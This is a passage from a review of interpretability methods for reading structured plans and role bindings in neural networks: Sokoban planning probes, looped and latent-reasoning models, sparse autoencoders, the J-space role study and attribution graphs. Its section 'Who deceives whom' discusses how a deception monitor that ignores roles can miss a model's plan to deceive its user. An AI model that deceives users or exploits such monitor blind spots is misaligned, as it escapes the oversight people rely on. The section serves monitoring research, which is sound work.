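The one-square comparison is too easy to beat, because knowing that a square is empty gives a probe almost no information about future routes. The patches are a fairer test, and probes of the network's state still do much better. The small gain from adding neighbours also suggests that the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

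### How a route grows and how it disappears

Bush and colleagues applied the probe at each tick and drew its predictions as arrows on the board. Chains of arrows grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met, often for several boxes at once. In one level, the first chain took a box down a corridor by the shortest route, but the box would have blocked the corridor and kept the player from getting past to finish the level. Over the next few ticks, a longer route replaced it.

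They also changed the board during the game. When they put a wall across a planned route, a new route appeared in all five of the examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in only three of five. These levels were built by hand and chosen for illustration, so they don't measure how often the network revises its plans successfully.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how another DRC revises its plan. Many of the 32 numbers at a square each represent a direction on their own, so the researchers could read the plan without a probe. They also found that when "right" is active at one square, the weights connecting these numbers activate "right" at the next square to the right. Weaker weights let the route turn a corner.

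Walls produce negative values, and the same weights spread these back along the route. In one level, a chain growing back from a target reached a junction, continued upwards, turned, and ran into a wall. The negative value travelled back and weakened the upward route until the other route from the junction replaced it. When the researchers forced the values near that wall to be positive, the network kept the upward route and planned through the wall.

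Unlike a left-to-right transformer, this network deletes parts of its plan. When it abandons a step, the number that represented that step falls. It removes finished steps in a similar way. When the player or a box moves, the new view of the board produces values that cancel the plan's representation of that move.

### Extra time to plan

If plans grow a few squares per tick, more ticks should give longer and better plans. Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five moves at the start of 1,000 games, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The probes' scores rose over those ticks, as the decoded plan came to match more of what the player eventually did. The researchers appear to have used the same probes throughout, trained only on the state after the last tick of a move, so some of the low early scores might come from a plan stored in a slightly different form.

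The network's behaviour supports the simpler explanation. In one set of levels, a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target permanently blocks the corridor. The network solved at least half of these levels without extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but it needed one, two and three stationary moves to do so when the corridor was 6, 10 and 14 squares long. This is expected if the plan has to grow backward from the far end before it can affect the first push.

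Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, noticed that the player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces the reward. During these circles the decoded plan grew by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 1.37 at matching moments in other games. Making the player stand still for six steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early circles, so most of them probably give the network more time to compute.

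It is less clear whether this counts as search. Bush and colleagues think it resembles a search that runs from both ends in parallel. The 2024 study found no sign that the network compares the values of several complete plans, though the researchers had low confidence in that conclusion. The later work found competition on a smaller scale, where directions at the same square suppress each other until the strongest one wins.

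### Planting a plan

To test whether the network uses what the probes read, Bush and colleagues added the probe's own weights to the state:

g_{x,y} ← g_{x,y} + w_k

They built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. They added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short path, and the vector for the right direction to the first square of the long path. The player then solved the level by the long path in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. With random vectors of similar length, it did so in 28% to 34% of cases. The same method made a box follow the longer route in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors.

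The researchers supplied only the first step of the long route. In the examples they show, the probe then found arrows along the rest of the route, so the network had apparently completed the plan. This is more convincing than a change to a single move would be.

The effect was weaker on standard difficult levels. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues edited a box's planned direction and changed its actual movement 49.3% of the time. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted any success, because some directions would have trapped the box. For the player's direction, the corresponding figures were 7.1% and 20.7%. They suggest that the rest of the board still held the old plan, which conflicted with the edit. When they stopped intervening, the network usually returned to a better plan.

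The probe was part of the problem. In the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the direction numbers they had identified by hand, and the success rate rose from 20.7% to 53.2% for the player and from 82.5% to 86.3% for boxes. They conclude that the probes had also given weight to numbers that merely correlate with the plan.

### Why the squares matter

In terms of tensor product representations, each square is a role and each direction is a filler. The network's design supplies the roles. Because the network uses the same weights at every square, "down" has the same code at all 64, so one small probe works for all of them.

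A plan can also be described as a list of moves in order. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the player's move from one to ten steps ahead. Each probe took a layer's entire state as input and had 10,240 weights, but these probes did only a little better than probes given the board. The network apparently organizes its plan by location rather than by time step. A researcher who had looked only for a list of moves might have concluded that there was no plan.

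A square-by-square readout can also grow with the board. The original network couldn't play on larger boards because its output layer had a fixed number of inputs. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that layer with small readouts at every square and combined their outputs into one move. Without further training, the network solved 64 of 484 levels that were both taller and wider than its training boards. On long zigzag levels, it succeeded up to 15 × 15 squares and failed from 16 × 16 onwards. When the later study multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.2, the network solved zigzags up to 25 × 25, so the earlier limit came from how far the network could extend a plan, not from the readout.

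An arrow and its square don't identify the box the arrow belongs to or show whether that box moves first or last. Two boxes may also need to leave the same square in different directions at different times. The DRC stores the later move in separate "long-term" numbers until the earlier one is finished. But a probe for the *next* push gives only one answer per square, so it reports only one of the two stored moves.

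This help comes from the grid and doesn't depend on repetition. Bush and colleagues also trained a network with 24 separate layers, none repeated, that kept the same grid of squares. Probes could read its plans square by square too, and they improved up to about layer 10 for boxes and layer 16 for the player. The researchers warn that other networks may not lay out their plans in space, in which case a probe would have to read the whole layer. Most language models have no such layout for the parts of a plan. Brinkmann and colleagues, for instance, had to work out where their tree-searching transformer kept each partial path before they could probe for it.

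### Loops without a grid

Looped transformers bring repetition to language models. They apply one block of layers several times before predicting the next token:

h_r = F(h_{r−1}, x)

where h_r is the state after loop r, F is the block and x is the prompt. Some models leave out x after the start. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, use this difference to classify eight such models. In a "carry" loop, the prompt survives only inside the state, whereas a "re-read" loop receives it again each time. This should matter for deletion, since a model that rereads the prompt can overwrite information and recover it later.

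One probe might work for every loop, since F never changes. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives some support for this. Many of the models it examines settle into a constant cycle, with the same stages of processing in each loop, so a probe trained on one layer of the block should also work on that layer in later loops. But if the cycle is truly constant, the probe will give the same output every time, because nothing changes between loops. In less stable models, the stages drift from loop to loop, and the processing fails to carry over to more loops than the models had in training. A fixed probe would probably fail on these models too.

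*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) points out that the same weights can also perform different operations in different loops, because the block receives a different state each time, and that readouts taken after each loop show different patterns of progress. It also cites a 2025 probing study by Lu and colleagues, in which the intermediate states did not always form a readable chain of reasoning. But on some algorithmic tasks, *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) found signs of a periodic computation that steps through a limited set of states. One probe might well work for every loop of that computation. The direct test is to train a probe on a model's early loops and apply it unchanged to the later ones, using problems where the correct intermediate state is known.

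### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Other models reason by producing extra vectors instead of text. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes the two main designs. Coconut feeds the final vector at one position back in as the input for the next. CODI also reasons in vectors, but it learns by matching its internal states to those of a model that reasons in words.

Each step in these models gets a new position and the old vectors stay available, so the record grows as it does in ordinary text. But in both models, the researcher fixes the number of reasoning vectors in advance for each dataset, according to *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026). The paper also cites earlier evidence that these vectors can be read with the model's own vocabulary. On maths problems that a model answered correctly, the result of a step could appear among the five highest-scoring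 tokens.

That doesn't hold for problems of every length. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) tested CODI on tasks that apply a polynomial repeatedly, such as squaring a number and adding 1, then doing the same to the result. The correct value after each step is known, and the study looked for it with vocabulary readouts, linear probes and patching. On short tasks, the intermediate values appeared at successive reasoning positions. On longer ones, the model kept only some of the later values, and on the hardest it left no recognisable sequence.

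The study attributes this partly to the algebra of the task, which sometimes lets a model compress several steps into one. Position is therefore a much less reliable guide here than a square is in Sokoban. A probe that finds the second intermediate value at the second position on a short problem may find nothing there on a longer one, because the model has skipped that value or lost it.

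## Feature dictionaries and relations between parts

A researcher probing CODI for the second step of a calculation has to know what that step should be. Sparse autoencoders don't need such a target. They learn a dictionary of features from activation vectors alone, and the researcher works out afterwards what each feature stands for, as Hanna and Mueller did when they found features for objects and clause ends. This makes them attractive when nobody has listed a computation's parts in advance. But a dictionary only lists parts, and a structure also depends on how its parts are related.

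### Encoding and decoding

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector h as a sum of a few learned directions. An encoder computes a list z with one number for each feature, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = D z + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, so a feature is either off or active with some positive strength. Each column of D is the direction of one feature and has length 1. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over many vectors:

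‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_i

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the feature activations, which keeps most features off. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k most active features.

This design assumes that one fixed dictionary is enough for every input, that features combine only by addition, and that each vector can be analysed without its neighbours. The number of active features can vary, so the readout can grow a little with the structure. But if one vector contains the same part twice, the feature for that part can only activate more strongly. And if a feature is active at one token and off at the next, the encoder can't show whether the model has deleted the part or just left it at the earlier token.

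### Two sentences with the same words

"The actor will see the chef" and "The chef will see the actor" contain the same words. The table shows which features each sentence should activate in a dictionary of words and in a dictionary of word-role pairs.

| Feature | The actor will see the chef | The chef will see the actor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actor | On | On |
| Chef | On | On |
| Actor as subject | On | Off |
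| Actor as object | Off | On |
| Chef as subject | Off | On |
| Chef as object | On | Off |

With only the first two features, the decoder rebuilds the same vector for both sentences and loses the relation. Separate features for "subject" and "object" wouldn't help, because both sentences have one of each. (Feature strengths could distinguish the sentences, for instance if "actor" were stronger when the actor is the subject, but the researcher would then have to discover that code.) The dictionary therefore needs a feature for each pair of word and role.

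Zhang and McCoy derived such features from the tensor product formula. For a word with filler vector f in role j, the encoder's weights and added number are

w = (W⁺)ᵀ (u_j ⊗ f)

b_w = −w · b

where W⁺, u_j and b are the same as in their linear probes. In fact, each feature is one row of the probe for its role, so the whole encoder amounts to the probes for all the roles stacked on top of each other.

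They compared these features with trained features on the same six models and simple sentences as before. A feature's score was the probability that it was more active on a sentence that had its word in its role than on one that didn't. The derived features scored between 94.9% and 99.98%, depending on the model. Features from sparse autoencoders trained without labels scored between 72.5% and 97.9%, although they generally reconstructed the vectors somewhat better.

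A dictionary of pairs needs 159 features for these sentences, because each of the 77 occupations can be subject or object and there are 5 verbs. It also lists "actor as subject" and "actor as object" as unrelated entries, although the formula connects them through a shared filler vector.

### One concept, several features

Wattenberg and Viégas use the term "echo features" for duplicates of the same feature in different roles. Matrix binding would produce them, because it can give a feature a nearly unrelated direction in each role. If m basic features can each appear in either place of an ordered pair, a sparse autoencoder would find 2m features. A list of three items would give three copies of each basic feature, and a tree could give one copy for every position.

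Tensor products could make this worse, because any two of the m features can combine, giving up to m² directions. Many combinations would be too rare for the dictionary to learn. In Wattenberg and Viégas's example, "inspiring" and "architecture" may both be common enough to learn while "inspiring architecture" is not. They call such missing features "dark matter". Deeply nested parts would probably be among the first things the dictionary misses, since most training text contains few of them.

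These arguments are conjectural, as Wattenberg and Viégas acknowledge. They mention a dictionary from 2023 that had one feature for prepositions in scientific text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but no general feature for prepositions. Those duplicates differ by subject matter rather than by role. Bogdan and Lindsey found that a model stores the current and the previous character's traits in nearly unrelated directions, which is closer to what the theory predicts.

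Duplicates also make a model harder to control, because removing one copy of a feature may leave another to influence what the model writes next. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for a single matrix that maps many features onto their duplicates. Such a matrix would be strong evidence for echo features, and researchers could use it to identify which entries in the dictionary belong together.

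### Why dictionaries split categories

Larger dictionaries often replace a broad feature with narrower ones. For example, a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) may split into separate features for digits and letters in base64. In a related effect called absorption, a broad feature stays in the dictionary but doesn't activate on some inputs that fit it. A feature for words that start with S might not activate on "short", because "short" has its own feature.

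*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) traces both effects to the training objective. Suppose the vector for a labrador is the sum of a "dog" direction and a perpendicular "labrador" direction, each of length 1. Reconstructing it with two features, one for each direction, takes a total strength of 2. A single feature that points along the sum needs a strength of only √2, or about 1.41, so it gets a smaller penalty.

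Dorrell derives a condition that any two features in an optimal dictionary must meet. It uses the second feature's activity, with the average subtracted and the result rescaled so that "off" becomes −1. While the first feature is off, this rescaled activity must cover a range that includes −cos θ, where θ is the angle between the features' directions. If the first feature is "dog" and the second is "labrador", the second is always off when the first is, so the range contains only −1. Cos θ must then be 1, which would make the two features identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain a feature that is active only when another one is. It can instead split "dog" into separate breeds or turn "dog" off for labradors, so that the features are never active together.

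This theory concerns categories, but its condition depends only on when features are active, so it should also apply to parts of a structure. For instance, a program can't have an "else" branch without an "if". If one vector represents both, a dictionary may merge them or learn features for particular kinds of "if" statement. With an unlimited number of features, the objective favours a separate feature for every data point that lies in a new direction. Each arrangement of a structure could then have its own feature, and the dictionary would no longer show the parts.

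Dorrell checked the condition on a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of features on the kind of text it was trained on. Violations appeared on French and German text and on code. One feature that responded to islands and beaches in English text was active in code only within nested indentation, where a more general feature for spaces was also always active. Researchers could therefore use the test to detect when a dictionary doesn't suit new data, although a dictionary can pass it without being optimal.

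Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about large dictionaries. They assume that a model builds its vectors from a fixed set of "atomic" features, only a few of which are active at once, and prove that larger dictionaries recover more of these features, starting with the most common. Broad features that disappear at medium sizes should then return at larger ones. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models. As the dictionary grew, recovery of a feature for words starting with "a" got worse and then improved. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a close match in every larger dictionary.

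Dorrell's theory penalises the total strength of the active features, so using two features for a labrador incurs a larger penalty than using one. Peng and colleagues' theory limits only the number of active features, so "dog" and "labrador" can both be active if the limit allows it. The dip for words starting with "a" disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries the same limit as the largest ones. Splitting therefore seems to depend heavily on how the researcher enforces sparsity. But their vectors represented whole texts, and they recovered hierarchies of categories, such as food, potatoes and hash browns. They didn't test whether a dictionary records who did what.

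### New combinations of known features

A structure that changes during computation will often produce combinations of concepts that the dictionary's training data did not include. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that linear probes and sparse autoencoders are both unreliable on such combinations, even when the network represents every concept as a direction. The problem comes from superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions.

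Suppose a vector of two numbers represents three concepts. Only one concept is active at a time, with a strength of 1 or 2.

| Concept | Direction | At strength 1 | At strength 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| C | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (1.6, 1.2) |

A linear probe can't detect C reliably. The vector for C at strength 1 equals 0.4 × (2, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 1), so its score on any linear probe is a weighted average of the scores for A at strength 2 and B at strength 1. If both of those scores fall below the probe's threshold, as they should, C's score does too. A standard sparse autoencoder has the same problem here, because its encoder computes each feature from a linear score.

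Sparse coding avoids this by solving a separate problem for each input. It keeps the dictionary D fixed and searches for the list z that minimises

½‖h − Dz‖² + λ Σ z_i

The search can represent (0.8, 0.6) with C at strength 1, or with A at 0.8 and B at 0.6. It chooses C because the total strength is lower, at 1 instead of 1.4. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that if 100 out of a million concepts are active, this kind of search needs a vector of about 920 numbers, while linear readouts need about 20,000. They give 4,096 as a typical vector length in a transformer.

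The researchers tested new combinations by training on data in which, for example, the first concept occurred with the second and the second with the third, and then testing on the first with the third. Sparse autoencoders did badly on the new pairs, mainly because they had learned the wrong dictionary directions. Their encoders also learn shortcuts from the combinations in the training data, but the gap remained when the researchers kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with a search for each input's code. The same search with the true dictionary was almost perfect at every size they tested. An older method, which alternates between searching for codes and adjusting the dictionary, found better directions in small problems but also failed when there were many concepts.

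The true dictionary of a real language model is unknown. Even so, running a separate search for each input with a learned dictionary beat ordinary sparse autoencoders on all eight classification datasets for Gemma-2-2B, so the approach seems worthwhile.

The search can't add entries to the dictionary. If the training data never had a chef as the object, the dictionary may have no feature for "chef as object", and the search will have to describe the sentence with other features. A tensor product representation could construct the missing direction from the vectors for "chef" and "object", if the network binds words and roles systematically.

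### Dictionaries with parents and children

Some recent sparse autoencoders learn relations between features during training. Most arrange the features in trees, so each feature has at most one parent. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, allow a feature to have several. Their method, AG-SAE, evaluates whole sets of possible parents for each feature, including the empty set. It accepts a set of parents only if they are all active in most of the places where the child is active and their combined contribution resembles the child's. The child must also improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve. The method then retrains the dictionary using this graph, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

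In an artificial test with 24 features, eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. AG-SAE recovered every set of parents. Two methods limited to trees each found two of the eight single parents and none of the pairs, because a tree allows each feature only one parent. On Gemma-2-2B, AG-SAE gave 5.4% of the active features several parents and 17.7% a single parent, and left about 65% with no relations.

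One learned feature responded to mentions of the appellant in a lawsuit. Of its three parents, one responded to appeals in court, one to words such as "appeal" and "appellant", and one to parties in litigation. All three parents were active in 91% of the places where the child was active. When all three were active, the child was also active in 99% of cases.

Shen and colleagues tested whether sampled relations were stable on new text, whether the child added anything, and whether a language model judged the relation to make sense. For AG-SAE, 69.6% of relations passed all three tests, compared with 40.6% when the researchers added a graph to an ordinary sparse autoencoder after training. Absorption was also much lower (9.2 against 51.4 on a standard measure). This doesn't contradict Dorrell's result, because AG-SAE changes the training objective.

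AG-SAE's graph stays the same for every text once training ends. "Appellant" has the same three parents whether Smith is appealing against Jones or Jones against Smith. Such a graph organises the model's concepts but doesn't describe a particular lawsuit, whose structure the model has to build from the text and revise if the next paragraph reverses the parties. Researchers can trace how features influence each other on a single input, but that produces a different kind of graph.

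### What the context predicts

An ordinary sparse autoencoder analyses each token's vector separately, so shuffling a text's vectors would not change how it analyses them. *Priors in Time* (2025) takes their order into account with a method called temporal feature analysis, which splits each vector into a part that can be predicted from the preceding tokens and a remainder that is new at this token. Slowly changing information, such as the topic, should mostly end up in the first part, and information specific to the new word in the second.

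The study found that this method parsed garden-path sentences correctly, while existing sparse autoencoders had trouble with them. This makes sense because the word that forces a revision matters for how it differs from what the context suggested. In "Even though the band left the party went on", the remainder at "went" should contain evidence for a new clause.

But separating old from new does not necessarily show what the model has deleted. The earlier words still suggest that the band left the party, so the predictable part at "went" could contain the abandoned reading even if the model no longer uses it. A researcher could test whether the model still uses that part by removing it and checking whether the model's answers change.

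### The J-space

The readout that Gurnee and colleagues used to swap "Spanish" for "French" is also a feature dictionary, with one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. The J-space part of a vector is a sum of the few directions that reconstruct the vector best. This part accounts for only 6 to 7% of the variation in activations, but swapping concepts within it can change what the model does.

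Researchers can read this dictionary without labelling its features, since each one already has a name. This has made it a candidate for monitoring a model's reasoning before it answers. But the names are words that don't indicate roles, and Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the J-space records which concept has which role.

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested this for agents (who does something) and patients (who it is done to). They used three open models: Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. The last was the only one that had been trained to follow instructions. Each model read 2,400 sentences in groups of four, which varied both the role of a person and their place in the sentence. After each sentence, the researchers asked a question such as "Who treated someone?" In one group, the probabilities of the two possible answers were:

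| Sentence | Doctor | Lawyer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | 99.4% | 0.02% |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | 99.5% | 0.02% |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | 26.7% | 72.6% |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | 8.5% | 90.9% |

The model favours the right person each time, so it must represent the roles somewhere. To find out where, Dawlah and colleagues trained linear probes on the vector at the end of the sentence, taken about three quarters of the way up the network. They probed four versions of this vector: the full residual stream, its J-space part (made of up to 16 word directions), the remainder after subtracting the J-space part, and, as a control, the vector's projection onto a random subspace with as many dimensions as the J-space part. Chance accuracy was 50%.

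| Model | Full residual stream | Everything outside the J-space part | Random directions | J-space part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.989 | 0.984 | 0.643 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.975 | 0.949 | 0.589 | 0.573 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.978 | 0.974 | 0.590 | 0.574 |

The J-space part did slightly worse than random directions, and removing it from the stream made little difference. Nonlinear probes didn't help, although they can find some codes that a linear probe misses. Adjusting the probe's training raised the J-space score to 0.645 at best, but the random directions then scored at least 0.678.

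### Failed transfer to new pairs

The scores in the table are for pairs of people that the probes had seen in training. When Dawlah and colleagues trained probes on two pairs, such as doctor and nurse or teacher and student, and tested them on a third, accuracy at the end of the sentence was below chance, at 0.320 for the J-space part and 0.283 for the full stream. Because probes on the full stream also failed, this result isn't evidence against the J-space in particular. Dawlah and colleagues attribute the result to how they set up the probes.

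At the person's own token, probes on the full stream transferred weakly, scoring 0.594 to 0.644. The J-space part stayed close to chance, at 0.510 to 0.524. Projections of the full stream onto random directions scored 0.713 on Qwen, well above the full stream's 0.594. A projection can't contain more information than the original vector, so these scores also depend on how easily the probe overfits.

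The near-perfect accuracy of 0.989 therefore doesn't show that the probe detects agents in general. It may have learned "doctor as agent" and "nurse as agent" separately, like entries in a dictionary of word-role pairs. With only three pairs of people, there was little need for it to learn anything more general.

### Steering and removing the J-space

Dawlah and colleagues next tried to change the roles. For each person, they found the direction that most increased the model's preference for that person as the answer, then added or subtracted it. In Gemma-3-12B, adding it multiplied the odds of that answer by about 2.6, and subtracting it divided them by about 2.7. A random direction had almost no effect. The larger Gemma model also responded in both directions, but Qwen didn't.

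A push can do this just by making a word more likely everywhere. If it makes "doctor" equally more likely after "The doctor treated the lawyer" and after "The lawyer treated the doctor", it hasn't changed the model's representation of who treated whom. So the researchers measured whether the push changed the gap between the two sentences in how likely the word was. The push did change the gap, but no more than a push along the direction for someone who wasn't in the sentence. At one strength on Gemma-3-27B-IT, the changes were −0.057 and −0.056.

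This negative result is weak because the researchers' check on their editing method failed. They swapped the J-space directions of two people, such as a doctor and a nurse, which should have made the model more likely to name the other person. That probability rose by at most 0.0048, but they had required a rise of at least 0.05. Their edits may have been too weak to affect the roles, possibly in part because they changed only one layer at a time.

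In the last experiment, they removed a vector's ten most active J-space directions while the model was running. They measured how much of its normal preference for the right answer the model lost on role questions, then subtracted the loss on questions about which person fitted a professional description. The table gives the results at the person's own token.

| Model | Role accuracy before | Role accuracy after | Extra damage to roles | Extra damage from random directions |
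| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.0% | 76.8% | 0.014 | −0.009 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 88.3% | 73.6% | 0.273 | 0.101 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 99.0% | 74.0% | 0.275 | 0.006 |

Gemma-3-27B-IT is the only clear positive case. It still answered 92% of the other questions correctly, and the result held for three versions of the word directions. Removing the directions at the end of the sentence had almost no effect in any model. Dawlah and colleagues discount the similar figure for Gemma-3-12B because that model also got worse at the other questions, and the two kinds of question weren't equally difficult for it to begin with. The result is therefore inconclusive on whether Gemma-3-12B can do without the J-space. Qwen is the only model with a clean negative result at this token.

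Gemma-3-27B-IT differs from Gemma-3-12B in both size and training, so the cause of the effect is unclear. Another puzzle is that removing the J-space damages roles even though a probe can hardly read them there. One possible explanation is that the J-space holds clues to the role. The most active words in this model's J-space included "Passive" and "noun". Whether a sentence is passive doesn't reveal the doctor's role unless you also know whether the doctor comes first, so a linear probe could miss the role even though the model needs the clue. A nonlinear probe could combine the two, but Dawlah and colleagues give detailed scores for such probes only for the other two models.

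### Who deceives whom

Monitors need to distinguish who is doing what to whom, because a model's plan to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive the model. A monitor that outputs only "model", "user", "plan" and "deceive" will respond the same way to both. It could still alert someone to look more closely, but it would also raise the alarm whenever a user tried to trick the model, and an operator who learned to ignore those alarms might miss the serious case.

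The roles were readable from the rest of the residual stream, so a better monitor could add a probe for them. The probe would need training on many different pairs, including models and users, since the probes here didn't transfer reliably between pairs. The binding subspace that Feng and colleagues used might be a better starting point, because it matches tokens with each other and doesn't need a separate feature for every pair. Either method would still have to work on plans that a model forms itself. Dawlah and colleagues tested models only on reading sentences that state plainly who did what.

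## Readouts whose output can grow with the computation

A feature dictionary shows which features are active in a vector, but not how they affect each other. An attribution graph adds these connections for one input. It has a node for each active feature and an arrow wherever one node contributes to another, so it can be as large as the input requires. Language decoders are even more flexible because they describe an activation vector's content in words. With either method, the researcher doesn't have to list the possible structures in advance.

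### Replacing the MLPs with features

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built their graphs from a "replacement model", which uses features in place of the network's MLPs. The features come from a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a vector from itself, whereas a transcoder reads the vector going into an MLP and predicts what the MLP will output. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one:

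a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a_1 + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ is the list of feature activations and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. E and D are tables of learned numbers, and JumpReLU sets any number below a threshold to 0. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million features, and an average of 235 were active per token.

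The replacement for an 18-layer research model matched the original's most likely next token on only 50% of test prompts. To study one input, the researchers therefore add back whatever the features missed and copy the attention patterns and rescaling factors from the original run. On that input, the corrected model gives exactly the original's output, and its only remaining nonlinear step is the features' thresholds.

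### Choosing the nodes and arrows

The graph has four kinds of node: the input tokens, the active features, the leftover errors and the candidates for the next token. A feature that is active at three tokens gives three nodes. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) defines the feature nodes as every combination of layer ℓ, token t and feature k with a positive activation:

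V = {(ℓ, t, k) : f_{ℓ,t,k} > 0}

The graph has no fixed size. The strength of an arrow from node s to node t is the activation of s times the total weight of the linear paths between them. The strengths of the arrows into a feature add up to its input before the threshold is applied.

Even a short prompt can give millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes with the most influence on the output. They rescale the arrows into each node so that their absolute strengths add up to 1, multiply the strengths along each path and add up the paths. Suppose the output gets 0.7 of its input from feature P and 0.3 from feature Q, while P gets 0.6 of its input from feature R and Q gets 0.5 from R. The influence of R on the output is then

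0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57

If A is the matrix of rescaled arrows, B = A + A² + A³ + … gives the influence between every pair of nodes. The table shows the effect of different cut-offs for one prompt, which asked for an acronym. Completeness measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from nodes still in the graph, rather than from errors or removed nodes.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
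| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The same computation can therefore have a graph of 27 nodes or 236. The graph also depends on the choice of transcoder. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a path through seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features at layer 1. So although an attribution graph can grow with the computation, its size doesn't measure how many parts the computation has.

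Even pruned graphs are hard to read, so the researchers group nodes with similar roles by hand. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku on "calc: 36+59=" has parallel paths, unlike the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1. On one path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Other paths use the approximate sizes of the numbers to activate a feature for sums near 92. Together, these two features activate a feature for sums ending in 95.

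The model needs something like the "6 + 9" feature, because no feature can detect a sum directly from the two numbers. Before the threshold, a feature's input is a number g that depends on the first operand plus a number k that depends on the second. It follows that

[g(1) + k(4)] + [g(2) + k(3)] = [g(1) + k(3)] + [g(2) + k(4)]

A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But if both are above the threshold, at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must be too, so the feature would also respond to a wrong sum. The model therefore has to compute an intermediate result first. Methods that don't need a target have an advantage here, because few researchers would have thought to train a probe for "6 + 9".

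To check the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of chosen features in the original model. When they reversed "ends in 6", the last-digit path weakened and the approximate path stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, although 6 + 6 would give a last digit of 2. When they reversed the approximate-size features, the last-digit path was unaffected.

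### How far the checks go

These experiments can't test every part of the graph. The researchers kept the attention patterns fixed, so a mistake about attention would not show up. Their method also guarantees that some direct effects on other features agree with the graph. For this reason, the companion study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) treats changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

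Ameisen and colleagues also compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. *DifFRACT* (2026) found comparable agreement in a related test on an image generator, although the 86 targets came from the paper's own case studies.

Long chains are less reliable. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in its corrected replacement. The effects were similar one layer later (cosine similarity about 0.8) but diverged considerably over further layers. This is a problem for deeply nested structures, which may take many steps to build. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

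### What the graph leaves out

The biggest omission is the reason for each attention pattern. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph connects this to the earlier "Sally". But the graph doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt". Language models seem to bind many parts by matching them through attention, so a graph for the boxes task would probably show where "jar" came from but not how the model matched it to Box 1.

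*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) adds explanations of attention to the graph. An attention score depends on the features at two tokens, so explaining it requires considering pairs of features. With 200 active features at each token, one score involves 40,000 pairs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* divides the space that attention uses for matching into a few interpretable parts, including some for binding.

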